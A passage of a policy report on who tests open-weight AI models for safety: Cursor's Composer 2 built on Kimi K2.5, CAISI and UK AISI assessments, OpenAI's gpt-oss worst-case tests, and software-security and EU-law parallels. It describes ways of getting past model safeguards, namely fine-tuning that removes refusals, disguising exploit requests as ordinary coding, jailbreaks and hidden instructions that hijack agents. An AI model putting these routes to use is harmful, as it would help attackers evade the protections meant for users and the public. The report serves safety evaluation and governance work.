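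The press mainly discussed who deserved credit for the model's ability. The Decoder guessed that Cursor didn't name Kimi because that would have meant admitting it couldn't build a leading model by itself. The omission also meant that customers who wanted to check the base model's safety record before using Composer 2 on their company's code wouldn't have known which model to look up.

### A licence that asks only for a name

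Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), written for the earlier Kimi K2, is a standard permissive licence with one added condition, which requires public credit in some cases. A commercial product that uses the model must prominently display the name "Kimi K2" if it has more than 100 million monthly users or brings in more than $20 million a month. A commenter in *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, an online discussion of the K2.5 release, quotes the same clause with "Kimi K2.5" as the name to display.

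According to Willison, the later Kimi K3 licence also has a $20 million revenue threshold, but it covers twelve months instead of one.

Cursor was far below the user threshold but had probably passed the revenue threshold. The Decoder reports that Cursor had more than a million daily users and around 50,000 business customers in March 2026. Its subscriptions start at $20 a month, so a million paying users would bring in $20 million a month. Some of those users presumably paid nothing, but business contracts would have added to the total.

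Whether Cursor broke the licence is less clear. The clause requires Kimi's name in the product's interface, but Sanger apologised for leaving it out of a blog post. The agreement through Fireworks may also have replaced the standard terms. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that the next version appeared in Cursor's menu as "cursor-composer-2-5", without Kimi's name, though the name could have appeared elsewhere.

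The licence doesn't require builders to do any safety work, such as repeating tests, passing on known weaknesses or reporting accidents to Moonshot. Moonshot supplies the model "as is" and disclaims liability. If Cursor had displayed the name from the first day, its customers would have known whose model they were using, but not whether anyone had checked the model's refusals after Cursor's training.

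### Cursor's published tests

Cursor compared three open models before choosing a base, using three private tests described in an appendix to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. The first consisted of factual questions about programming. The second had the model reconstruct a file after a long series of edits and measured how far the result was from the correct text. The third measured how well each model predicted Cursor's unpublished code.

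| Open model | Programming questions answered correctly | Error in reconstructed files (lower is better) | Error in predicting Cursor's code, in millions (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 |

DeepSeek V3.2 did best on two of the three tests, but Cursor's researchers say they chose Kimi for its generally strong performance and for practical reasons, such as how efficiently it ran on their systems. They don't mention refusals, resistance to jailbreaks or safety documentation. Their stated reasons fit Chae and colleagues' finding that models with better safety documentation didn't attract more downloads.

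After training the model, the researchers tested its coding and also checked whether it followed instructions, coped with vague requests and interruptions, and left code alone when a user had only asked a question. Some of these checks matter for safety in a broad sense, because an agent that edits files without permission can destroy someone's work. But none of them tests how the model responds to misuse, such as a request to break into a computer. The appendices don't include a misuse test either. They compare base models, list the contributors, and work through another coding task.

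During training, the team also ran the practice tasks on isolated virtual machines and controlled their internet access to limit any effect on outsiders. It watched for unwanted habits, such as the model writing long stretches of reasoning into code comments, and sometimes changed the rewards to discourage them. These measures make training safer for outsiders and the model more pleasant to use, but they don't show what the model will do for a user with bad intentions.

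The benchmark table in Cursor's report counts refusals by other companies' models as failures. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, OpenAI's safety filters blocked five tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3 Codex. Cursor scored each as zero and disclosed this in a footnote. Both OpenAI models still beat Composer 2 on that test, and zero is a reasonable score for a customer with a legitimate job to finish. But this scoring rewards a company for having no filters, because a filter can only lower a model's score, even when it blocks something it should.

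Cursor may have run misuse tests that it didn't publish, or it may rely on filters around its product, but a report about training methods can't establish either. Cursor (2026) lists an August announcement that the company had earned AIUC-1, a certification for agent security and reliability. That suggests Cursor does some security work that its technical report leaves out, though the certificate isn't a published result on what Composer will refuse.

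A published result would be especially useful here because Cursor's training changed all of the model's weights, which generally damaged refusals more than LoRA did in the small-model experiments. Those experiments can't show whether refusals survived in a trillion-parameter model trained differently, but Cursor could easily find out by testing Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 on a list of harmful requests. It has already published scores for both on its own coding benchmark, where Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3.

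### Composer 2.5 and a new owner

Cursor released Composer 2.5 on 18 May 2026, again built on Kimi K2.5. Handy AI named the base model in an article that day, so this time customers could find out from the start. Cursor still kept the training data secret, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Cursor had used 25 times as many artificial training tasks as before and added written feedback to the reinforcement learning.

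Handy AI reports that Cursor's own training made up 85 percent of the total computing for Composer 2.5. If Cursor calculated this percentage the same way as the one for Composer 2, its training grew from about three times the computing used for the base model to between five and six times. Customers could therefore learn even less about Composer 2.5 than about Composer 2 from any safety tests that Moonshot ran on K2.5.

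The split between the two companies may not last much longer. In April, SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models, obtained the right to buy Cursor. It completed the purchase in August for $60 billion (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). By July, SpaceX and Cursor had already trained Grok 4.5 together (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). By the end of November, SpaceX had renamed the Cursor product Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). DeepLearning.AI's article adds that Cursor was training new models from scratch and might soon stop relying on Moonshot.

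If Cursor switches to models from its parent company, a single owner will decide how much to spend on safety at both stages. That would stop one company from leaving the work to the other, but outsiders might find it even harder to see who tested what.

### Government and outside tests of open models

Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K2.5* compares the model with leading closed models on capability benchmarks. Independent evaluators have published more about the safety of Kimi models, but their main results are for the versions before and after K2.5.

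The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. It measured the model's skill at hacking, programming, science and maths, and how far it repeated the Chinese government's positions. The model agreed with about 26 percent of those positions when asked in Chinese and 7 percent in English. A company that builds on a base model without documenting it could pass on this kind of bias unknowingly. CAISI didn't report how often K2 Thinking refused harmful requests, and it appears not to have published an evaluation of K2.5.

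In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested the newer Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or carry out attacks. K3's cyber skills were well behind those of the best closed models. In 41 tasks involving flaws in the Chrome browser's code, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average. But in one of ten attempts, it completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

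The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-protected company. The two institutes published their assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights, so Moonshot had a little time to strengthen K3's refusals.

Moonshot publishes K3's weights and also runs its own paid service, so the split can exist within a single company too. Anzen Research, which audited K3's honesty, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks, warns that some of its refusal results measure the provider's behaviour as well as the model's. If a test doesn't separate the two, readers could attribute refusals to the open model that came from a filter Moonshot never released.

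The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. The article suggests that this could explain why K3 is better at general tasks than at hacking, since Moonshot may have collected few answers about hacking. If so, K3's weakness at hacking is due more to gaps in the copied material than to any safety work at Moonshot.

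CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes tests of whether the model would refuse hacking requests. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, had published no results of its own on hacking ability, safeguards, or the security of agents. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests that had an openly malicious purpose, even when the testers used a known jailbreak. CAISI then gave it ten tasks that involved building a working exploit step by step, without stating any malicious purpose, and it refused none of them.

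This difference matters for coding agents such as Composer. A user who wants help with an attack can present it as ordinary technical work, and testing the model only on plainly harmful requests won't show how it responds to disguised ones. Other results were better. GLM-5.2 seemed less likely than other open models to be hijacked by instructions hidden in an email or document. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

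CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from the downloaded weights, but tested the American closed models with their usual filters on. The gap in results therefore reflects filters as well as training. This would be an unfair comparison of the companies' training methods, but it is useful to a builder, who gets only the weights from Z.ai.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model on 5 August 2025. It had filtered hazardous biological material from the pretraining data and trained the models to refuse harmful requests. Its researchers then studied what could happen if someone removed these safeguards. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that safety tests for open models usually cover only the released version, even though attackers can retrain it.

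The team first trained the larger model to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its other abilities. This confirmed that refusal training wouldn't stop a capable attacker. To find out how dangerous the model could become without it, the team trained the model further on biology, with web search, and on computer-security competitions.

The altered model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, where it was a point ahead. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", its threshold for a model that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI and the non-profit SecureBio ran four more biology tests, on which the altered model did about as well as o3 overall. On most of OpenAI's own tests, some existing open model already scored close to the released version of gpt-oss. Wallace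 and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open models but wouldn't advance them much.

The comparison was somewhat harsh on gpt-oss, because the team didn't retrain the rival open models in the same way. But judging new models against existing open ones lets each publisher pass with a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, even if open models become much more dangerous over several releases.

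Outside experts also reviewed the methods. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, such as adding more relevant biology training and reporting refusals before and after retraining. METR (2025) notes that OpenAI counts nine as adopted. METR's own table adds up to eight, probably because it leaves out a request for clear criteria for rating a model "High", which METR considered only partly addressed. OpenAI replied to that request that it had internal thresholds for biology but didn't share them.

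METR's independence had limits. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI also reviewed METR's text before publication and asked METR to remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study. METR says its conclusions didn't change. Even so, outsiders know much more about how OpenAI tested gpt-oss than about any misuse testing of Composer 2.

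The review also points out that OpenAI's tests assumed an attacker with limited resources. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the new weights, which the tests would not cover. Cursor also did major retraining on Kimi, although it did so for code and kept the result private. OpenAI's results therefore don't show whether a model is safe after another company has retrained it that heavily.

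OpenAI warns in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that some builders will need to add extra safeguards themselves to match those around the models it hosts. Moonshot's licence contains no comparable warning.

### A product apparently built on DeepSeek R1

In OpenAI's study, Wallace and colleagues also tested another company's product, Perplexity Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports. They wanted to estimate how much web access would add to an open model's knowledge of biology. They describe the product as "implied" to be the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with either further training or extra software for browsing.

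This case is less well documented than Composer 2's. OpenAI, a competitor of both companies, tested the product's knowledge of biology without being sure which model it used or whether Perplexity had changed that model's weights. CAISI has tested versions of R1 for capability and censorship, but those scores may understate what a product with web search can do. They also can't show whether any further training by Perplexity affected the model's refusals.

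### Money spent on safety

There appears to be no public figure for what Moonshot, Cursor, Z.ai or Perplexity spent on the safety of these models, or for what OpenAI spent on testing gpt-oss. Without these figures, we can't use spending to judge whether the split causes underfunding.

Two computing figures in the documents do not measure OpenAI's safety spending. The seven-figure dollar budget that Wallace and colleagues mention is a hypothetical attacker's, not OpenAI's. OpenAI also reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $4.2 million at roughly $2 per chip-hour, the rental price implied by Olmo 3's figures. That is the cost of training the model, and it doesn't show how much of the work concerned safety.

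Z.ai and Cursor could probably each have raised the money for a thorough round of misuse tests. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and its market value had reached $65 billion by July 2026, according to CAISI. SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor. But Cursor was under pressure to cut costs. The Decoder reports that Cursor's consumer subscriptions were losing money in March 2026. Misuse testing is also unlikely to bring in many new subscribers.

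Governments have paid for some of the testing. CAISI provided the servers and staff to measure GLM-5.2's safeguards, which Z.ai had published nothing about. This gave the public information it wouldn't otherwise have had, but a publisher that expects a government to test its model may have less reason to test it itself. The economic models predict a similar problem between publishers and builders.

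OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is evidence that publishers sometimes invest in the safety of models they give away. OpenAI had a reputation and a large closed business to protect, so it may have gained more from careful testing than Moonshot or Z.ai would have. A handful of companies is too small a sample to show how common such testing is, but it seems to depend on more than whether a company releases base models or builds on them.

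### Who tested, who published and who took the credit

The table covers published work only, so a gap doesn't mean that a company did no testing.

| Case | Who tested the base or open model | Who tested the derivative or product | Who published results | Who received public credit or blame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot for capability; Cursor for coding | Cursor for coding and agent behaviour; no misuse test in its report | Moonshot and Cursor | Cursor took the credit at launch, then the blame for not naming Kimi |
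| Perplexity Deep Research, apparently built on DeepSeek R1 | CAISI for capability and censorship; OpenAI for biology | OpenAI for biology | CAISI and OpenAI | Perplexity's name is on the product; OpenAI had to infer DeepSeek's role |
| Kimi K3, both as open weights and as Moonshot's own service | UK AISI and CAISI for hacking and safeguards | Anzen Research, with some results that reflect a provider's behaviour | UK AISI and CAISI; Anzen Research | Moonshot, which a US official accused of copying from Anthropic's model |
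| GLM-5.2, as open weights | Z.ai for capability; CAISI for capability, security and safeguards | No derivative tested | Z.ai and CAISI | Z.ai, for strong capability and mixed safeguards |
| gpt-oss, as open weights | OpenAI and SecureBio; METR reviewed the methods | OpenAI, on versions it altered itself; major retraining by other companies was out of scope | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI, for the testing and for the thresholds it kept private |

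## What open-source software shows about shared maintenance

Companies have built paid products on free software for decades. Each can use a shared component and leave its security to someone else, much as a company building on an open model can assume the publisher has dealt with safety. Software is the older industry, so there is a record of how this turned out and how companies and governments responded.

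### Heartbleed and the money that followed

In April 2014, researchers disclosed a flaw called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. A computer could send a server a short "heartbeat" message to check that their connection was still open, and the server would send the same text back. The message stated its own length, but OpenSSL didn't check whether the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a few letters, claim to have sent thousands, and receive whatever was stored next to them in the server's memory. According to Krawczyk, writing for Digital Trends, that could include passwords and credit card numbers.

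LinuxInsider described OpenSSL as the most widely used encryption on the web and said that most major commercial firms relied on it. Few of them paid for its upkeep. MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking?* reported that the project had 11 developers, its foundation had only one full-time employee, and it had received $2,000 in donations the year before. ACM Queue estimated that $2,000 would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time, and OpenSSL had more than half a million lines of code to maintain.

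The foundation also sold consulting and support, though this never brought in more than $1 million a year. Krawczyk explains that the support contracts covered problems specific to each client. Companies were therefore willing to pay for help with their own problems, but hardly any paid for work that benefited everyone. The firms in Tsoy's model of AI suppliers face the same difficulty.

Seventeen days after the disclosure, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund financed by technology companies. The fund had reached $5.4 million by the end of May, according to InternetNews' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014). On 29 May, the Linux Foundation (2014) announced the first grants, which went to OpenSSL and two other widely used projects, one for setting computers'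 clocks and one for remote login. Another grant paid for an outside audit of OpenSSL's code.

The grant to OpenSSL paid for two full-time developers, SecurityWeek reported. By March 2015 the project had four people working full time, two on three-year fellowships from the Linux Foundation and two paid from donations and commercial income. Steve Marquess, who handled the project's business affairs, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the extra staff were one reason it was finding and fixing so many flaws. Marquess was also its fundraiser and had an interest in saying so, but going from one full-time developer to four was a real improvement, though still short of the "half dozen" he had asked for just after Heartbleed.

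Nobody can show that more money would have prevented the OpenSSL flaw. InternetNews calls the lack of resources one of many potential reasons for it, and well-funded teams also release software with serious flaws. The timing of companies' spending is clearer evidence, because they had relied on OpenSSL for years but paid for more developers only after the flaw became public.

### Whether the funding lasted

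ACM Queue argued soon afterwards that the new money for OpenSSL had not solved the wider problem. Nine years after Heartbleed, OpenSSL's own funding problem was not entirely solved either. OpenSSL (2023) reported eight corporate sponsors, along with smaller donations. The money helped maintain hardware and infrastructure, but it was not large or stable enough to hire people.

Since 2020 the project's main income had come from support contracts. Some customers wanted technical help, others needed to meet a US government encryption standard, and others still ran old versions that no longer received free support. This income is steadier than sponsorship because each customer gets something it needs. But the customers also decide much of the work, whereas in 2014 Marquess had wanted developers who could look after the code without having to chase commercial work.

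Few projects have had as much publicity about their lack of money as OpenSSL. If voluntary sponsorship couldn't pay its developers, less famous projects probably find it even harder to fund maintenance that way.

### How Drupal fixes a flaw

Besides money, maintenance requires someone to receive reports of security flaws, get the right people to write a fix, and tell users about it before attackers can exploit the flaw. The security team for Drupal, a free program for running websites, has written down how it does this.

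A person who finds a flaw reports it privately. According to Drupal, the team member on duty that week confirms the flaw and invites the maintainers of the affected code into a private discussion. The maintainers write a fix, the team reviews it, and they agree on a Wednesday to release it. For add-on modules, the maintainer puts the fix into the public code less than 24 hours before the release, with a description that doesn't mention security, because attackers can read the code too. The team then publishes the new version with an advisory that tells site owners what to do.

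Under Drupal's policy, if a module's maintainer doesn't respond and the deadline passes without a fix, the security team publishes an advisory that recommends switching the module off, and marks the module as unsupported. Users then at least know that nobody is maintaining it. There is no comparable procedure for a fine-tuned model whose developer has stopped maintaining it.

In May 2026 the team handled a flaw that let anyone on the internet, without an account, send commands to the databases behind some Drupal sites. The advisory from Drupal (2026) gave the flaw a public catalogue number, CVE-2026-9082, and rated its severity 20 out of 25, based on six questions such as how difficult the attack is and how much private data it exposes. The advisory also named the affected versions, the only affected database system (PostgreSQL), the person who reported the flaw and the seven people who fixed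 it.

The same release contained fixes from Symfony and Twig, two other open-source projects whose code Drupal uses. They had coordinated their announcements with Drupal's, so site owners could install all the fixes at once.

### What paying customers get

An open-core company has to decide which security work to give away with the free component and which to sell. Drupal's security fixes are free, but getting protection earlier costs money. Drupal's *Protection live before the advisory drops* describes a service called Drupal Steward, which starts at $15 a month. Steward puts a firewall in front of a customer's site to block traffic that would exploit a particular flaw. The security team writes the firewall's rules while preparing the free fix.

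For example, Drupal's *Upcoming highly critical release on May 20, 2026* (2026) told all site owners on 18 May to keep time free two days later to patch the May flaw, because attackers might develop exploits within hours or days. Sites using Steward were already protected from the known forms of attack, according to the notice, but all other sites had to wait for the patch.

Acquia, which sells hosting for Drupal sites, is closer to an ordinary open-core company. Acquia says that Drupal's security team warns it about highly critical flaws, and that it then uses its firewall to block attacks before the flaws are announced publicly. Acquia's customers and people who run Drupal for free get the same patch. Acquia has good reason to want the flaws fixed, because its own product runs on Drupal and the firewall can't replace the patch.

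According to the Drupal Association, part of the income from Steward supports the security team, so customers who pay for their own protection also help pay for everyone's. But the service is worth more when the days around an announcement are more dangerous for people who haven't bought it, so a team that earns money this way has to be careful that free users don't wait longer than necessary. The two days' notice in May was justified because site owners needed time to get their staff ready.

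Safety training is usually divided differently from open-source maintenance. A company like Cursor keeps its additional training private, and nothing obliges it to share improvements with the base model's publisher. Cursor also has less reason to share them than Acquia does, because its finished model doesn't depend on later repairs to the base.

### Manufacturers and stewards in European law

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) replaces some of this goodwill with legal duties. It covers hardware and software that connects to a device or network and is supplied commercially in the EU. The heaviest duties fall on the manufacturer, the company that puts the product on the market. A "steward" is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use but does not sell it.

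| Role | Main duties | Start date | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturer | Assess risks, design the product securely, fix flaws for at least five years in most cases, report attacks and severe incidents | Reporting: 11 September 2026; other duties: 11 December 2027 | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Steward | Keep a written security policy, cooperate with authorities, report attacks on software it helps to develop | 11 December 2027 | None |
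| Contributor who doesn't control the project | None | – | None |

ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) confirms that stewards' reporting duties start 15 months after manufacturers'. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the website that receives the reports. A manufacturer has 24 hours to send a first warning after it learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and 72 hours to send a fuller account. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

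Most products contain code that the manufacturer didn't write. The Act requires the manufacturer to take care that these components, including free ones that nobody sells, don't make its product insecure. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must tell whoever maintains it, deal with the flaw in its own product, and share any fix it writes with the maintainer. For instance, a company that sells routers containing OpenSSL will no longer be allowed to repair its own copy without telling OpenSSL's maintainers.

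The manufacturer doesn't have to pay the maintainer, though. The Act could bring OpenSSL more reports and finished fixes, but someone still has to review them. The Act also allows the European Commission to set up voluntary programmes for checking the security of open-source components, which could spare manufacturers from each repeating the same checks.

A company that substantially modifies someone else's product and supplies it to others takes on a manufacturer's duties. These cover only the part it changed, unless the change affects the security of the whole product. A company that offers a free version of its open-source software alongside a nearly identical paid one is the manufacturer of the paid version and has only a steward's duties for the free one, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the European Commission published in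 July 2026. The guidance isn't legally binding.

In the game by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, strict rules for the downstream company alone could lead the upstream one to do less. That danger is smaller here because many open-source projects earn little from their users and have no large security budget to cut. The duty to send fixes upstream also counters it. It is too early for evidence because most of the duties haven't started. Muncaster (2026), in *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*, reported the Open Source Security Foundation's warning that 66 percent of open-source practitioners were unprepared for the deadline or didn't know about it.

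### Where models differ from software

A Drupal site owner can install a security patch and keep the site's own content and add-on modules, although some owners never install patches and others run versions too old to receive full support. Retraining a base model, by contrast, doesn't update the models that other companies have already made from it. Their weights came from further training on the old version, and there is usually no way to merge in the new one.

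If Moonshot released a safer Kimi K2.5, for example, Cursor would have to repeat its extensive training on the new weights to benefit fully. Han and Takahashi's repair is more like a software update because one patch works for a whole family of models, but it has side effects, so each builder would have to test the result.

Software users also generally want the repair. Heartbleed exposed the passwords of websites' customers, so the websites' owners had a strong reason to install the fix. But someone who has downloaded a model to help with a cyberattack has no reason to install better refusals. Drupal doesn't try to prevent this kind of misuse of its own software. In *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es, Drupal's founder Dries Buytaert points out that anyone can use Drupal to run a fraudulent website, and argues that the site's owner, not the project, is responsible for that.

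Flaws in a model are also much harder to describe than flaws in software. A site owner could read the May advisory and find out in a minute whether the site was affected. Unsafe model behaviour mostly has no catalogue number, agreed severity score or list of affected versions. A model may refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth, or refuse it in English and answer it in another language. Measurements are uncertain too, because AI judges can disagree about the same reply, as they did for Han and Takahashi. Records of which model came from which are incomplete, so a publisher that found a dangerous weakness couldn't be sure whom to warn.

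The legal definitions don't fit well either. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a flaw is "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A person who gets harmful instructions from a model on their own computer is the system's owner, so their misuse would not count, however much harm followed. An attack that takes over a company's AI agent through a hidden instruction in an email would fit the definition much better.

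### Lessons that still apply

The history of OpenSSL supports the worry about underfunding, but it is a closer parallel for small teams that maintain popular fine-tuned models or shared testing tools than for large publishers of open models. OpenSSL had very little money. Large publishers such as Meta and Alibaba can afford to spend more on safety, though they may lack a reason to. Any pooled fund for AI safety tools would need a plan for the years after its first grants run out, when public attention has moved on.

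Drupal's way of handling security reports would need few changes to work for models. A publisher could offer a private address for reporting dangerous behaviour, promise a reply by a certain date, and warn registered builders and hosting companies before announcing the problem. The publisher couldn't warn people who had downloaded the weights anonymously, but early warning would still help the companies that serve the most users, which could add a filter while they decided whether to retrain.

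Filters are the part of AI safety most like ordinary software. A publisher could write one rule against a new jailbreak and send it to every host, much as Drupal's team sends firewall rules to Steward customers. The rule could work even on models that other companies had retrained, but it would need testing on each one because it might block legitimate work in a medical or security product. It also wouldn't affect anyone who ran the model privately without a filter. Drupal says that Steward blocks only some kinds of flaw, and model filters are similarly limited because a user can often disguise a harmful task as an ordinary one.

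The principle that sellers must answer for components they didn't write also applies to products built on open models, but sellers have to check those components differently. A software company can often learn what it needs from a component's version number and a list of known flaws, while a company that builds on an open model has to test the finished product after its own training. If it finds a weakness that was already in the base model, reporting it to the publisher would help everyone else who builds on that model, even if each of them has to fix it separately.

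Buytaert would go further and give each party duties that match what it controls. The model's developer would be responsible for testing and release decisions, the site that distributes the model for records of origin, and the company that builds the product for permissions. Buytaert, who founded Drupal and co-founded Acquia, has made his career in open-source software and says he firmly favours open weights. But he accepts that a government should be able to block a release that would make mass-casualty harm much easier, if blocking it would reduce the danger. Drupal's team can correct a bad release by publishing another one the next week, while a model's publisher can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

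## How current law and licences assign responsibility

Regulation sets companies' duties in advance, and liability law determines who compensates an injured person. A licence binds only the people and companies that accept it. As of December 2026, the company that sells a finished product is most likely to be held responsible for it. The publisher of a free base model has fewer duties, and someone who weakens that model's safeguards and gives the result away may have almost none.

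### What the EU AI Act requires of publishers

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has separate rules for AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and for the general-purpose models inside them. A company that develops a general-purpose model and offers it in the EU under its own name is the model's "provider", even if it charges nothing or is based elsewhere. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. When a developer uploads its model to a site such as Hugging Face, the provider is the developer, not the site.

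Most of a provider's duties concern information. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the provider must keep technical documentation, including test results, that the authorities can request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. None of these duties requires the provider to train the model to refuse requests.

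Providers of free and open-source models don't have to supply either kind of documentation. To qualify, they must publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information, and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The usage information must cover the model's capabilities and limitations, but the guidelines don't mention test results. The exemption therefore removes the duty that would help a builder most. Chae and colleagues found little in the model cards of popular open models, so the exemption's rationale, that an open release is already transparent, is optimistic.

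The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", as the European Commission's *Recital 104* page confirms. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The provider must then test the model adversarially, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

| Model | Documentation | Copyright policy and data summary | Risk testing, incident reports and security |
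| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary closed model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ordinary free and open-source model | No | Yes | No |
| Any model with systemic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b probably falls below the threshold for systemic risk. Its 2.1 million chip-hours of training come to about 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations, assuming the chip speed used in the guidelines and no idle time. Private synthetic training data could add to the total, and the Commission can designate a model because of its capabilities. Unless one of these exceptions applied, the Act wouldn't have required OpenAI's worst-case tests.

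### When earning money ends the exemption

A publisher can also lose the exemption by making money from its model. The European Commission's *Recital 103* page excludes models provided for a price or "otherwise monetised", including through technical support or related services. Read literally, the exclusion could cover almost every commercial publisher of open models.

The European Commission reads it more narrowly. A publisher may sell optional services and a premium version with advanced features, as long as the free version remains fully usable. An open-core company can therefore give away a base model, sell a better closed one and keep the exemption for the base.

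Under the guidelines, a licence isn't free and open-source if it requires a further agreement above a certain number of users, and charging for use above a certain scale counts as monetisation. Kimi K3's licence, which requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, would probably not qualify. The earlier Kimi licence only requires large users to display the model's name, a kind of condition the guidelines allow. A publisher that starts charging its largest users may therefore have to start documenting its model for builders too.

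A publisher outside the EU can avoid being treated as a provider by clearly barring people from distributing or using its model in the EU. If a builder puts the model into a product for the EU market anyway, the guidelines treat the builder as the model's provider.

### The one-third test, applied to Composer 2

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the EU AI Act doesn't say who is responsible after someone else modifies a general-purpose model. The European Commission treats the modifier as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its main indicator is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. The new provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them.

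If the modifier can't find or estimate the original figure, it instead uses a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary model or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

Composer 2 shows how the test works. By a Cursor executive's account, the base, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, made up about a quarter of the computing. If Moonshot's training is one unit, then:

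- Cursor's training = 3 units
- Threshold = 1/3 of a unit
- Cursor's training ÷ threshold = 9

Cursor would far exceed the threshold for being the provider of Composer 2. It would stay below the threshold only if Kimi K2.5 accounted for more than three quarters of the total training compute.

The result depends on an informal remark and on which computing counts. For an ordinary model, the guidelines count only computing that directly contributes to updating the weights. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes to attempting tasks, and Cursor might argue that these attempts don't count. But eight ninths of Cursor's computing would have to be excluded to bring the total down to the threshold. If the one-quarter figure covers only pretraining, as The Decoder reports, Cursor's additional pretraining would be enough by itself to exceed the threshold.

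Composer 2 also has to be available in the EU and count as general-purpose. The guidelines treat code as text but exclude models that can do only narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech. Cursor could argue that coding is a narrow task, but it is hard to call a model narrow when it follows instructions in English, plans its work and explains the result.

Composer 2 may even pass the threshold for systemic risk, although its base, Kimi K2.5, probably doesn't. According to Moonshot's published figures, Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 30.5 trillion tokens, including the training of the earlier Kimi K2. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six, a rule of thumb in the guidelines, gives 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations. A company that starts from existing weights has to include the computing used to train them when it checks for systemic risk. If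 Kimi K2.5 accounts for a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2, the total is about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

That estimate is rough, because the rule of thumb is meant for models that use all their parameters for every token, and the executive may have counted computing differently. If the estimate is right, Cursor would have to notify the Commission and carry out the kind of misuse testing that its technical report doesn't mention. It could also try to show that Composer 2 is less capable than the most advanced models and so poses no systemic risk. Customers might not learn much either way, because most of the documentation required by the Act goes to regulators and to companies that build on the model.

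### Small changes that the test misses

The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to whether the change makes it less safe. Guo and colleagues removed most of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals by training it five times on 100 harmless examples. Even at 200 tokens per example, that is 100,000 tokens, whereas Meta pretrained the model on roughly 15 trillion. The run was tens of millions of times too small to meet the one-third test.

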